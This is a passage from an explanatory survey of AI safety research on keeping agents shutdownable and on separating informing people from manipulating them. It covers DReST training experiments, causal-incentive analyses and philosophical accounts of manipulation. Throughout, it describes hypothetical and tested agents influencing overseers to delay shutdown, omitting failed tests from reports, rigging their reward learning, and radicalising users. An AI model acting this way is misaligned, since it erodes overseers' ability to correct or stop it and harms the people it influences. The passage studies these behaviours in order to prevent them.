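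Neutrality+ allows the agent to invest. Suppose an investment brings −1 in the first step and 10 in each of the next two, and shutdown may come after any of the three. The totals are −1, 9 and 19, which sum to 27. Not investing brings 0, so the agent invests, even though it would lose 1 if shutdown came after the first step. It would also write software that stops heavy machinery on command, provided its ranking of early shutdowns counts the damage the machines would do after the shutdown. For example, stopping on command scores 4 + 9.99 = 13.99, and ignoring the command scores −1,000 + 10 = −990.

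The agent's restraint depends on influence having a cost. If reassuring the overseer cost nothing, the agent would have no preference between Leave and Reassure, so it might reassure her. Thornley and his co-authors therefore assume that for every way of resisting shutdown, there is a way of allowing it that is better at some length and no worse at any. This assumption fails if alarming her saves 0.1 in electricity at no cost. Alarm then scores 14.2, and the agent alarms her, as it would under LCDT or utility indifference.

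Neutrality also doesn't apply if an act, such as disconnecting the button, is certain to prevent early shutdown, because the two options no longer leave the same lengths possible. If the agent thought there was even a one-in-a-million chance of early shutdown after disconnecting the button, it would again refuse to give up 0.5.

### Training an agent to vary the length

To train an agent to satisfy POST, Thornley and his co-authors use a method called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories (DReST). The agent plays the same small task many times, and each time it can choose how long the attempt lasts. It gets less reward for choosing a length it has already chosen often. In attempt i, the reward for collecting a coin of value c is

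λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m.

Here λ is a constant between 0 and 1, a is the number of earlier attempts in which the agent chose the same length, and k is the number of lengths available. The term (i − 1)/k is the number of times the agent would have chosen each length so far if it had divided its choices evenly. Dividing by m, the most the agent could have collected at the chosen length, gives the best result at every length the same value.

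Suppose there are two lengths, λ is 0.9, and the agent has chosen the long one in its first ten attempts. The multiplier in the eleventh is 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59 for another long attempt and 0.9⁻⁵ ≈ 1.69 for a short one. An agent that remembered its earlier attempts could alternate, so the designers prevent it from remembering or observing them. Its best policy is then to choose the length at random and do as well as possible at that length. Thornley and his co-authors prove that every optimal policy does this over any series of more than one attempt.

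Two scores measure the result. With L for the length that the policy produces and C for the value of the coins it collects, discounted for delay, they are

Neutrality = −Σ Pr(L = l) × log₂ Pr(L = l)

Usefulness = Σ Pr(L = l) × E[C | L = l] / max E[C | L = l].

The neutrality score measures how evenly the agent divides its choices between lengths. It is different from the Neutrality condition, which concerns how the agent chooses under uncertainty. With two lengths, an even split scores 1, a 90–10 split about 0.47, and always choosing the same length 0. The usefulness score is the average share of coins the agent collects out of those it could have reached at the length it chose.

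### Experiments in gridworlds

Thornley and his co-authors first tested DReST on simple agents in gridworlds, which are small maps divided into squares. In their main example, an attempt lasts four steps, or eight if the agent presses a button that delays shutdown. The agent can reach a coin worth 2 without pressing the button and a coin worth 3 after pressing it. They trained ten agents with DReST and ten with a reward equal to the value of the coins, giving each agent 131,072 attempts. The agents rewarded by coin value nearly always pressed the button, while the DReST agents pressed it about half the time and then took the best coin they could reach.

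These agents learned a separate policy for every situation in a single map, so the experiment couldn't show whether the behaviour would carry over to a new map. Cullen and colleagues trained neural networks on 976 gridworlds and tested them on 200 others with different designs. They used two common training algorithms, PPO and A2C, and trained five networks with each combination of algorithm and reward.

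| Agents | Neutrality score | Usefulness score |
|---|---|---|
| One map, ordinary reward | 0.199 | 0.936 |
| One map, DReST | 0.995 | 0.900 |
| New maps, PPO, ordinary reward | 0.000 | 0.667 |
| New maps, PPO, DReST | 0.747 | 0.742 |
| New maps, A2C, ordinary reward | 0.000 | 0.635 |
| New maps, A2C, DReST | 0.769 | 0.742 |

On new maps, the DReST networks were more useful than the ordinary networks, which surprised Cullen and colleagues. On the training maps, the ordinary PPO networks were more useful, scoring 0.947 against 0.886. Cullen and colleagues suggest that acting at random keeps a network from fitting its training maps too closely. Variety in the training maps also helped. After 20 million steps, PPO networks trained with DReST on only the 34 basic designs scored 0.524 for neutrality on new maps, compared with 0.805 for networks that had also trained on rotated, reflected and shifted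 copies.

In complex tasks, designers may not know m, the best possible result at each length. Thornley and his co-authors tested how much this matters by leaving m out and varying the value of one coin while the other stayed at 1. The neutrality score remained above 0.5 for every value from 0.1 to 10, so a rough estimate of m may be good enough. They argue that an agent needs only a fairly even split between lengths, because spending resources to bias a coin toss is just as wasteful if the coin was already somewhat biased.

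### Tests on language models

Cullen and colleagues also trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, on 400 written descriptions of gridworlds. In 1,000 new descriptions, a model trained with an ordinary reward always pressed the button and took the more valuable coin. A model trained with DReST did this 436 times, and the other 564 times it left the button alone and took the coin it could still reach. Although the coin values varied between descriptions, the model showed no reliable preference for either length, as we'd expect if its preferences were incomplete but not if it were indifferent.

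They then gave the models a choice much like the one in the overseer example. In one prompt, a human overseer will probably shut the agent down early, but the agent can influence when she does it.

| Option | Early shutdown | Late shutdown | Expected coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't influence her | 90% chance, 21 coins | 10% chance, 46 coins | 23.5 |
| Influence her | 25% chance, 8 coins | 75% chance, 30 coins | 24.5 |

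Influencing her brings one more coin on average but fewer coins at either length, so an agent that satisfied Neutrality would never do it. The ordinary models influenced her in 91% of cases and the DReST models in 47%. This is a large reduction, but 47% is roughly what we'd see if DReST had only taught the models to pick between two options at random.

A later version of the study, also called *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, provides better evidence. It trained two larger models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 2,048 prompts about ordinary work such as writing a policy memo. After training, both models scored above 0.99 for neutrality on new kinds of task and almost always chose the best result available at each length.

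The researchers then tested the models on 500 prompts in which changing the time of shutdown lowered the quality of the model's work. In one, the model is drafting a speech for a mayor. If it does nothing, there is a 60% chance of an early shutdown with a draft that scores 4, and a 40% chance of a late one with a draft that scores 9. It can reduce the chance of an early shutdown to 30%, but then the drafts score 3 and 8. This raises the expected score from 6 to 6.5 but lowers the score by 1 whether the shutdown is early or late.

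| Model | Average probability of influencing shutdown | Share of prompts where influence was the likelier choice |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen before DReST | 0.620 | 59.4% |
| Qwen after DReST | 0.297 | 0.6% |
| Llama before DReST | 0.418 | 53.0% |
| Llama after DReST | 0.227 | 0% |

Learning to choose at random would have moved these averages towards 0.5. Llama started below 0.5 and moved further away, while Qwen started above it and ended well below. The training prompts never involved uncertainty about the time of shutdown, so the models must have carried over something they learned from choosing between known lengths. But Neutrality requires a probability of 0, and a model that sampled its answers would still influence shutdown in a fifth to a third of cases.

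Further tests checked whether the models had just learned to avoid changing when shutdown happens. Qwen tended to change the timing when this improved the score at each length, showed almost no preference when it left those scores unchanged, and weakly tended to avoid the change when it lowered them. This is close to what Neutrality requires. Llama tended not to change the timing even when this would have improved the score at each length, so it seems to have learned to avoid such changes more generally. All these models chose from short lists of options with the consequences stated, which is far easier than working out how an act would affect an overseer.

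### Whether the gaps get filled in

Incomplete preferences can lead an agent through a series of choices to an outcome it likes less than the one it started with. Suppose a POST agent starts with a long history worth four coins. It has no preference between this and a short history worth two, so it may swap. It also has no preference between the short history and an equally long one worth three, so it may swap again. It has now exchanged four coins for three over the same length of time, although neither swap went against its preferences.

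The agent can prevent this by never accepting an option that is worse than one it has already turned down. But after the first swap, it would then reliably refuse the second and keep the short history instead of the long one worth three coins, just as if it preferred the short one. If this happened often enough, the agent might come to behave as though its preferences were complete, and again have reasons to hasten or delay shutdown.

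This does not have to happen in every series of choices. The rule excludes only options that are worse than something the agent gave up, so the agent could still swap the short history for a long one worth five coins. An agent that considered both swaps in advance could also rule out the plan that ends with three coins and choose at random between the other two plans. It would then still have no preference about length.

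An agent that can commit itself in advance raises a harder problem. Suppose it is equally likely to get either of two jobs and can freely choose how long to run in each.

| Job | Short history | Long history |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 10 |
| Second | 5 | 6 |

If the agent tosses a coin in either job, its average is 3 when the history is short and 8 when it is long. If it commits to a long history in the first job and a short one in the second, the averages are 5 and 10. The commitment is better at both lengths, so Neutrality requires the agent to make it, even if doing so means giving up almost 2. The agent will then always delay shutdown in the first job.

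An agent that decides only after seeing the job has no such reason to delay shutdown, because it is comparing histories of different lengths. Designers might therefore want an agent to choose one act at a time. But an agent that follows FDT chooses a whole policy, so it could get the same result as binding itself even if it had no means of doing so.

The same weakness appears in the example Soares and colleagues used against utility indifference, in which an agent can build a mechanical arm that presses the shutdown button if a coin lands tails. Suppose shutdown is worth 4 however the coin lands. Without the arm, the agent expects 5 from a long history and 4 from a short one, for a sum of 9. With the arm, a long history occurs only after heads and is worth 10, so the sum is 14 and the agent builds the arm. Neutrality+ ignores how likely each length is, but the value it assigns to a length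 still depends on what that length implies about the coin.

### The tax dodger

Thorstad objects that a POST agent reasons like someone with a bad argument for not paying taxes. The tax dodger argues that he will either go to jail or not, and that he shouldn't pay because he is better off keeping his money in both cases. He overlooks that paying makes jail less likely. Suppose the tax is 10, jail is as bad as losing 100, and the chance of jail is 80% if he doesn't pay and 1% if he does. Not paying is better by 10 in either case, but his expected loss is 80 if he doesn't pay and 11 if he does.

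In the overseer example, an agent that chooses Leave gives up 8.9 − 7 = 1.9 by its original utility function, because reassuring the overseer would have made the better outcome more likely.

Thorstad illustrates the loss with two policies in a gridworld. An attempt lasts two steps, but the agent can add three by pressing a button. The patient policy presses it and collects both coins on the map. The impatient policy doesn't press it and, let us suppose, has time to collect only one. Both have the highest possible usefulness score, because each collects everything available in the time it has. A fully neutral agent chooses between them at random, so it collects

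0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5 coins

on average, a quarter less than an agent that always presses the button. If the longer attempt offered 100 coins, the neutral agent would average 50.5 and forgo 49.5. Thorstad points out that this loss has no upper limit, since designers can add coins to the longer attempt without making the agent any more likely to press the button. As a share of what the patient policy collects, the loss approaches half when there are two lengths, and with more lengths it can be greater still.

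Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their usefulness score differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense. Their reason, which Thornley and his co-authors gave earlier, is that an agent trained to collect as many coins as possible would always choose the longer attempt, and an agent with that preference might resist shutdown. Cullen and colleagues want the agent to collect more coins without acquiring a preference about length. They also don't expect it to choose at random between resisting and allowing shutdown in the real world, where both lengths are usually possible and resisting usually uses resources.

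The comparison with the tax dodger is therefore only partly fair. He wants to stay out of jail, so his reasoning defeats his own purposes. A POST agent knows that its act can change when it shuts down, but it has no preference about that. It loses nothing by its own standards, though the people who wanted the work done do lose something.

That loss could be large in ordinary use. Suppose a report will be worth 100 to its readers if the agent has time to finish it and 20 if it doesn't, and the agent has a 10% chance of having time. Asking for an extension would take effort worth 1 and raise that chance to 90%. This would increase the report's expected value from 28 to 91, after subtracting the effort. But the agent doesn't ask, because asking would leave it 1 worse off whether it had the extra time or not. People would have to notice that it needed more time and arrange the extension themselves.

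Thornley argues that such agents can still be useful, because someone who couldn't affect the date of their death would still have reason to work and plan. Cullen and colleagues have not yet measured how much neutral agents achieve overall, which would test this claim. They see POST as a backstop in case training gives an agent the wrong goals, and Thornley expects it to be easier to train than good goals, because the rule is simple and the length of a history is easy to observe. Thorstad calls the lost performance a safety tax, and thinks designers should first establish how likely agents are to resist shutdown when it matters. A POST agent gives up useful work for little benefit if resistance is rare, but the loss may be worth accepting if resistance is common and good goals are hard to train.

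## Whether informing people can be separated from steering them

LCDT, utility indifference and POST all weaken an agent's motive to influence people, but a useful agent sometimes has to change what people believe. The navigation program should warn a driver about ice on a bridge so that she takes another road. She would also take another road if the program falsely told her that the bridge had collapsed. Designers who want the warning without the lie need a rule that separates informing people from steering them, and that the agent can apply while it plans.

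### Finding the motive in a diagram

An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable if it could gain by influencing it. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, make this precise by asking what the agent would get if it kept its policy but the variable took the value that a different act would have given it. Write X(a) for the value of X under do(A = a), and U[X(a)] for the utility the agent would then receive. There is an incentive on X if, for every optimal policy, some act a gives

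E[U[X(a)]] ≠ E[U].

Their main example is a system that recommends posts to get clicks. To illustrate the definition with invented numbers, suppose a news app shows a user one post today and ten tomorrow. Today's post can be a local story or one written to provoke outrage. If the user develops a partisan taste, she becomes more predictable and clicks on seven of tomorrow's posts instead of four.

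| Today's post | Expected clicks today | Chance of partisan taste | Expected clicks tomorrow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local story | 0.6 | 0.1 | 4.3 | 4.9 |
| Outrage | 0.5 | 0.6 | 5.8 | 6.3 |

The app chooses the outrage post. If it showed the same post but her taste developed as it would have after the local story, the total would be 0.5 + 4.3 = 4.8 clicks instead of 6.3. Because the totals differ, the app has an instrumental control incentive on her taste, and it gains 1.5 clicks from the post's effect on that taste.

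Designers can look for such incentives without numbers. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram with a single decision allows such an incentive on a variable X exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision through X to a utility node. The user's original opinions also affect her clicks, and the app would gain if it could set them, but no arrow runs from the posts to opinions she already held. The test requires a correct diagram, and it can't show how strong an incentive is.

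The concept of an instrumental control incentive also can't separate the honest warning from the lie. In both cases a path runs from the program's message to the driver's belief, then to her choice of road, and then to the utility the program gets from her safety. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) offers a finer concept, intention, which it defines by the reasons for which an agent chose its policy. An instrumental control incentive depends instead on whether optimal policies would gain or lose by controlling a variable. But intention doesn't separate the two cases either, because an agent can intend to inform somebody just as it can intend to mislead her. The paper also proves that intention and control incentives share graphical criteria.

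Everitt and his co-authors remove the incentive in their example by changing the reward. They replace actual clicks with the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's preferences, so the system gains nothing by altering her opinions but still gains by finding posts she would like. The model has to predict what the user would click on if she still had her original opinions. If its training data came from people whose opinions earlier posts had already changed, the reward would reflect those changes. Everitt and his co-authors suggest training the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if the system offered it alone.

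### Leaving part of the person out of the objective

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, turn this remedy into a general method. They call part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to specify a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate action. A person's political beliefs are an example. Designers may have no defensible ranking of those beliefs, or may think it wrong to write one into a machine. The method has three steps:

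1. The designers mark the delicate part of the world, Z.
2. They choose a default act or policy, and estimate the value Z would take under it.
3. The agent chooses the act with the highest expected utility when Z takes that default value, whatever the agent actually does.

With ā for the default act, the agent maximises

E[U(a, Z(ā))],

the effect of its act that doesn't pass through Z. In the news app, suppose the default is to show whichever post is newest, which leaves a 10% chance of a partisan taste. Tomorrow's posts then count for 4.3 clicks in both cases. The local story is worth 0.6 + 4.3 = 4.9 and outrage 0.5 + 4.3 = 4.8, so the app shows the local story.

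In the overseer example, the designers could mark her decision about the button as delicate and make Leave the default. The agent would then value Leave at 7 and the other two acts at 6.5, the same figures as under LCDT. It would see no benefit in showing her sound test results.

The navigation program has a similar problem. If the designers mark the driver's beliefs as delicate, it treats her 90% chance of crossing the icy bridge as fixed and gives no warning. If they mark only her preferences as delicate, an honest warning is worth −3, against −18 for silence. But falsely telling her that the bridge has collapsed might cut her chance of crossing to 1%, compared with 10% after an honest warning. The lie would then be worth −0.01 × 20 − 1 = −1.2, so the program would choose it. A path-specific objective can protect one part of a person while leaving another open to influence, but it can't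 distinguish between honest and dishonest ways of influencing the same part.

Estimating Z(ā) is also difficult, because nobody can show a user one series of posts and observe how her tastes would have developed under another. Farquhar and his co-authors note that experiments alone can't identify these effects beyond a single step. Designers need a simulation or further assumptions about how people change.

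### Not trying to change someone, and trying not to change her

An agent with a path-specific objective doesn't try to change the delicate part of the world, but it may still change it. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path brings a reward of 1. A short path brings 10, but a person is standing on it beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. If the designers mark the person's position as delicate and hold it at its starting value, pushing appears to achieve nothing, so the agent takes the long path.

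Suppose the agent sometimes acts at random and pushes the person into the river by accident. From then on, it treats the river as the person's starting position and takes the short path. Farquhar and his co-authors consider this flexibility useful in many cases, since the agent responds to changes it didn't aim to cause. But its objective gives it no reason to pull the person out.

Side effects can be just as serious in the news app. If users clicked on the outrage post 70% of the time, the post would be worth 0.7 + 4.3 = 5.0, and the app would show it to get today's click. The user would be as likely to become partisan as if the app had shown the post for that purpose.

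An agent that tried not to change her would need a different objective. For example, it could count all its clicks but subtract 4 times the difference its post makes to her chance of becoming partisan, compared with the default. Outrage would then be worth 6.5 − 4 × 0.5 = 4.5 and the local story 4.9, so the app would show the local story. This kind of penalty also discourages changes she would welcome, such as a new interest in music. If the designers instead penalise any departure from her present tastes, the app gains an incentive to control her, and might hide news that would have changed her mind without its help.

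Farquhar and his co-authors accept that removing the motive makes an agent safe only if the delicate part of the world is stable, meaning that side effects are unlikely to harm it. They compare a stable system to a puzzle box, which opens when somebody presses the right spots but survives being used as a hammer. They think political preferences may be fairly stable, because people already face pressure from many directions. However, the posts that interest somebody most might also be the ones that radicalise her.

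Their own experiment used an unstable environment. They simulated ten types of user and ten types of article, and users became more interested in whatever the system showed them. Three versions of the path-specific objective slowed the drift in users' preferences with little loss of accuracy, but didn't stop it. Even random recommendations caused some drift. An accurate system shows people more of what they already like, which strengthens those tastes whether or not the change serves the system's objective.

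### Asking people what they want

An agent can also influence people when it seeks information. If it asks people about their goals, it learns from their answers, but it may also affect those answers by how, when or whom it asks. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, study agents that learn a reward function while pursuing it. They define two properties of the learning process, the rule that maps the agent's history of actions and observations to a reward function R.

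A process is *unriggable* if the reward function the agent expects to end up with, averaged over possible histories, is the same for every policy. Otherwise it is *riggable*, and the agent can push the result towards goals that are easier to satisfy.

A process is *uninfluenceable* if the correct reward function depends only on facts about the environment, and the agent's history is merely evidence of those facts. If μ is a possible environment and h a history, then

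P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h), summed over every μ.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes can be influenced. Armstrong and his co-authors illustrate this with a child who will become a banker or a doctor, depending on which career the first parent it asks recommends. A child who wants to be a banker can expect a reward of 10, and one who wants to be a doctor only 1.

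| What the parents would say | Learning process | What the child's choice of parent does |
|---|---|---|
| The mother says banker, the father doctor | Riggable | Decides the career |
| Each is equally likely to say either, independently | Unriggable but influenceable | Leaves the odds even, but can change the answer |
| They always agree | Uninfluenceable | Makes no difference |

In the riggable case, the child asks its mother, and would do so even if asking her lowered its reward by 1 in either career, because 9 as a banker is still more than 1 as a doctor. Judged by the reward for either career alone, asking the father would have been better. Armstrong and his co-authors prove that an agent with an unriggable process never makes this kind of sacrifice, where it is certain to do worse by every goal it is learning about.

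An influenceable process can go wrong even when the agent, like the child, can't improve its odds. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and its goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, the agent can reverse this goal, so that it wants the other side to win. Its chance of ending up wanting white to win is one half either way, so the process is unriggable. The agent still reverses its goal, because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

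Armstrong and colleagues also trained agents on a small map in which the father was closer than the mother. They treated the mother's answer as correct. When the parents' answers were independent, the agent saved time by asking the father and expected a reward of 5.2. Judged by what the mother would have said, it earned 2.45, while an agent designed to go by her answer earned 5.0. When both parents were certain to say "doctor", the agent asked neither. By staying officially undecided, it could collect the banker's money and count half of it. It expected a reward of 4.9 from this, but its true reward was −0.1.

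Their remedy, like the policy counterfactual for the concert robot, ties the goal to what would have happened under a default policy. An agent told to maximise whatever reward people write in an envelope an hour from now can write the reward itself. It gains nothing by doing so if its goal is what they would have written had nobody switched it on. This remedy makes any learning process uninfluenceable, but it requires designers to settle a great deal in advance. Armstrong and his co-authors say that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Designers who expect to make mistakes may prefer to keep the power to correct them.

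### Which default counts as no influence

The envelope and the path-specific objective both depend on what would have happened otherwise, so somebody has to define "otherwise". Farquhar and his co-authors describe three options. The designers can estimate how the delicate state would develop if the agent followed a trusted policy, estimate how it usually develops by itself, or hold it at its present value. Farquhar's team prefers the first option where a good simulation exists.

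The choice can reverse the agent's decision. Suppose the news app must buy articles today for use next month. Gardening articles will bring 6 clicks if the user still prefers gardening and 2 if she has turned to politics. Political articles will bring 3 clicks if she still prefers gardening and 8 if she has turned to politics. If q is the default chance that she turns to politics, the expected clicks are 6 − 4q for gardening articles and 3 + 5q for political ones, so the app buys political articles once q exceeds a third.

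| Default | q | Gardening | Politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her tastes stay as they are | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| She has no app | 0.1 | 5.6 | 3.5 |
| She keeps the old version of the app | 0.7 | 3.2 | 6.5 |

If the old app was already drawing people into politics, a default based on that app builds its influence into the new one. The new app buys political articles to prepare for a change in her taste and then shows them to her, though it doesn't try to cause the change.

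An agent's silence can also influence people who rely on it to speak up. Suppose there is ice on 10% of nights, and the navigation program has warned the driver on 90% of icy nights and never on others. If she hears no warning, her estimate of the chance of ice should fall from 10% to about 1%. If the program stayed silent on an icy night because silence was its default, it would mislead her.

For an overseer, a sensible default might therefore be a routine report whose contents she chose beforehand. Leaving out a failed test would then count as influence, and including it would not. But this lets the agent inform her only about things that somebody thought of when setting the default.

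### When the interaction helps to form the values

A default is even harder to choose if people's values develop partly through their interactions with the agent. A child may come to want a career by talking to their parents, in which case there was no earlier preference for the conversation to reveal. Many students take a course partly to come to care about something new.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model such cases in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* by letting the person's reward function change from step to step. The function depends on her *cognitive state*, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions. An agent influences her if her reward functions develop differently than they would if it always did nothing.

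In their main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories. With his original views he values this at −100, but once he has become a conspiracy theorist he values it at +100. Suppose doing nothing is worth 0. A system that adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them expects

−100 + 100 × (H − 1) = 100 × (H − 2)

from showing him conspiracies for H steps, so it converts him whenever H is greater than 2.

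Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives the system might have. The table applies them to the case where Bob starts with his original views and the system can act for at least three steps.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | What the system does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Bob's at each step | Shows conspiracies | Rewards changing people when the change pays off |
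| Final reward | Bob's at the end | Shows conspiracies | Ignores his earlier objections |
| Initial reward | Bob's at the start | Nothing | Can lock in the views he starts with |
| Natural shifts | That of the Bob who would have existed without the system | Nothing | Can't help him improve on that development |
| Constrained real-time reward | Bob's at each step, but his views must develop as they would have without the system | Nothing | Often allows only inaction |
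| Myopic reward | Bob's now, about the next step only | Nothing | Less capable, and may still choose clickbait |
| Privileged reward | That of a Bob the designers choose | Depends on their choice | Somebody has to choose |
| ParetoUD | That of every Bob who could exist | Nothing | Often allows only inaction |

Five of these objectives seem to handle Bob well without anyone having to choose the correct Bob, but other cases show their flaws. If Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist, the initial-reward system keeps him one, and converts him back if he changes his mind. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his initial wishes urges him to become a poet and keeps him one, even though he then rates every step at −10. It changes his values even though its objective ignores the change. The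 natural-shifts objective, which resembles the path-specific method, fails here too, because without the system he would have kept longing to be a poet.

There is also no safe length of time for the system to plan over. It benefits from converting Bob only if it plans at least three steps ahead. A shorter horizon would remove that incentive but could create one to recommend clickbait, which is worthwhile only if the plan ends before users lose trust in the recommendations.

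Their own proposal, ParetoUD, comes closest to a rule for permitting good influence. A policy is *unambiguously desirable* if it scores at least as well as doing nothing under every reward function the person could come to have. Among such policies, the system chooses one that no other can beat under one reward function without scoring worse under another. Under this rule, an educational program could teach somebody a skill that she would value both before and after learning it.

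However, the rule may forbid even a plain warning, because a cognitive state includes beliefs. Suppose the driver thinks the bridge is clear and that the other road would leave her 5 units worse off. She rates silence at −0.5, since she has only a 10% chance of taking the detour, and a warning at −0.9 × 5 − 1 = −5.5. Once she knows about the ice, she rates silence at −18 and the warning at −3. If her uninformed judgement is enough to rule out the warning, the program must keep quiet. Avoiding this result means giving more authority to her better-informed judgement, which is reasonable here, but the converted Bob also thinks that he is better informed.

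Carroll and his co-authors conclude that designers must trade off between a system that does very little and one that relies on contested judgements about which influence is acceptable. They also point out that the same mathematical structure can describe influence that seems desirable. For example, Bob might hate exercise lessons at first and love them once he is fit, with ratings of −100 and then +100. No rule that considers only the ratings could forbid the conspiracies and permit the lessons. The results come from small constructed examples, which show that each objective can fail but not how often it would. Carroll and his co-authors remain cautiously optimistic, because people often manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences should count.

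### Accounts of manipulation as rules for a planner

Philosophers have tried to define manipulation directly, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) finds no agreed definition. Two of the accounts it discusses, one that treats manipulation as hidden influence and one by Robert Noggle, are specific enough to try as rules for a planner.

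Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum hold that manipulation is hidden influence, meaning influence that works in a way people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. A planner could apply this by predicting whether a message would still work on someone who knew exactly how it was meant to work. For example, more patients may agree to an operation if the surgeon describes it as having a 90% survival rate rather than a 10% fatality rate. If that difference would vanish once patients understood why the surgeon chose those words, the planner should count the wording as hidden influence. An honest warning about ice passes the test, because it would still work if the driver knew exactly why the program was giving it. The false story about the bridge fails, because it works only while she doesn't know it is false.

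The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that manipulation isn't always hidden, since nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure are usually quite open. An agent that repeatedly begged its overseer not to press the button would hide nothing. *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* (Werner 2024) says that Susser and his co-authors would class open influence as either persuasion or coercion. That may be a fair use of the words, but a planner would need a further rule against pressure. It would also have to decide what to do about influence it can't avoid, since every report puts some fact first. The encyclopedia points out that this doesn't excuse exploiting the order, just as the unavoidable bumping on a crowded train doesn't excuse a passenger who deliberately bumps a rival for a job out of the door.

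Noggle's 1996 account starts from the idea that beliefs should be true and relevant, desires should fit what we think we have reason to do, and emotions should suit the situation. As Werner describes it, an influencer manipulates a person by intentionally moving her beliefs, desires or emotions away from what the *influencer* considers ideal for her. The standard for lying is similar, since a liar says what he himself thinks is false.

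This rule suits a planner well on matters of fact, because a planner has its own estimates. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 60% chance that it is safe to run, and its overseer thinks the chance is 50%. A full report of the agent's tests would raise her estimate to 60%. A report that left out the failures would raise it to 90%, which is further from the agent's estimate than her original 50%. The rule permits the full report and forbids the selective one, although both make her less likely to press the button. It also distinguishes the warning about ice from the story about the collapsed bridge, which the causal diagram couldn't do.

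The rule is much weaker for desires and emotions, where the agent has to supply an ideal for the other person. Werner imagines a man called Egon, who sincerely believes that other people's minds are in their ideal state when they serve his interests. On Noggle's account, Egon never manipulates anyone when he lies to or frightens people for his own benefit. Werner also describes a racist school principal who tries to make a student afraid and unable to think clearly because he believes she ought to be submissive. On this account, he isn't manipulating her either. Nor would an agent be manipulating its overseer if it steered the overseer into leaving the button alone, provided it thought that was the overseer's ideal state. Werner argues that because the account doesn't depend on whether the influencer's ideals are valid, it also offers less guidance to somebody worried about manipulating others.

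Even when the agent states only facts, it has to judge which ones are relevant. It might tell the overseer ten true things about its usefulness and not mention a data leak. Every belief it changed would then be closer to its own estimate. Noggle's standard would count this as manipulation if the agent thought the leak mattered more, but what matters depends partly on the overseer's values. And as Soares and his co-authors warned about penalties for deception, an agent that still gains by keeping her from pressing the button has a reason to look for messages that do so within the rule.

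The most recent proposals draw the line differently but still require such judgements. Massimo Renzo argued in 2025 that manipulation means intentionally interfering with a person's efforts to respond to her reasons, so that she does the wrong thing or does the right thing for the wrong reason. If a driver avoids an icy bridge because someone lied to her that it had collapsed, she does the right thing for the wrong reason, so Renzo's account counts the lie as manipulation even though it helps her. But the encyclopedia notes that accounts of this kind must specify which reasons count, for example those that serve her own interests or those that morality gives her. Cass Sunstein, also in 2025, proposed a right against manipulation and considered how law and policy could apply it to artificial intelligence. Courts and designers would still need a definition of manipulation to apply that right.

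The consequence-invariant training in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* suggests another way to separate informing from steering. If the training worked as intended, the predictor would have no reason to lie about the risk of ice or word its estimate selectively, whether the driver was likely to brake, turn back or ignore it. But it also wouldn't volunteer a warning in order to keep her off the bridge, so somebody else would have to decide that drivers should hear about ice.

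## Whether an agent with no motive to influence people leaves them in control

Researchers disagree about how much removing an agent's motive to change a person's decision protects her. The agent may still change her decision as a side effect, for example if it alarms her because doing so happens to save electricity. It may also let her lose control by not repairing a broken shutdown button, or by not telling her something she needs to know to decide whether to press it.

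Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, distinguishes an agent's effect on a variable from its motive to affect it. An agent has an *impact incentive* on a variable if every optimal policy makes the variable differ from its value under a baseline policy by more than some threshold. Unlike an instrumental control incentive, an impact incentive doesn't require the agent to gain from the difference, so it is possible whenever the variable and a utility node are both downstream of the decision. In the overseer example, designers could remove the arrow from the overseer's decision to the agent's utility, but she would still react to what the agent did, and the agent would still choose its act for other reasons.

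Whether an agent has a motive to influence people, or influences them only as a by-product, can also depend on which parts of the system we count as the agent. Carey's example is a Q-learner, which picks the act with the highest estimated reward. If we count the whole learner as the agent, it can benefit from shaping its future environment, but if we count only the part that picks the highest estimate, the same shaping is a side effect. The program behaves identically under both descriptions, so an influence shown as a side effect in a diagram may still be finely tuned to the agent's goal.

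### The shutdown problem as a causal diagram

Carey and Everitt set motives aside and ask how an agent must behave for a person to stay in control of it. Their causal diagram contains the path D₁ → H → D₂ → S → U:

- D₁ is what the agent does before she decides, which may affect her decision.
- H is her request, with H = 0 meaning "shut down".
- D₂ is the agent's response to the request.
- S records whether the agent and any systems it has built shut down, with S = 0 meaning that they did.
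- U is her utility, with 0 as a neutral level.

The diagram separates D₂ from S because an agent may try to obey and fail, for example if it has built other systems that keep running. U belongs to the person, so the diagram can show whether she ends up better off, which the table in the overseer example cannot.

The running example is a chatbot trained to keep people talking for as long as possible. The conversation is equally likely to be worth 1 or −1 to the user, and shutdown is worth 0. If the chatbot doesn't manipulate her, she asks it to stop exactly when the conversation is bad for her, so if it also obeys, it is worth 0.5 to her on average.

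Carey and Everitt call an agent *shutdown instructable* if it meets three conditions:

1. *Obedience.* A request for shutdown always brings one about: Pr(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1. Because H is set from outside, this covers even requests that she would never actually make.
2. *Vigilance.* She requests shutdown whenever, given what she knows, she can expect to be worse off if the agent carries on. The agent's conduct must leave her vigilant with probability 1.
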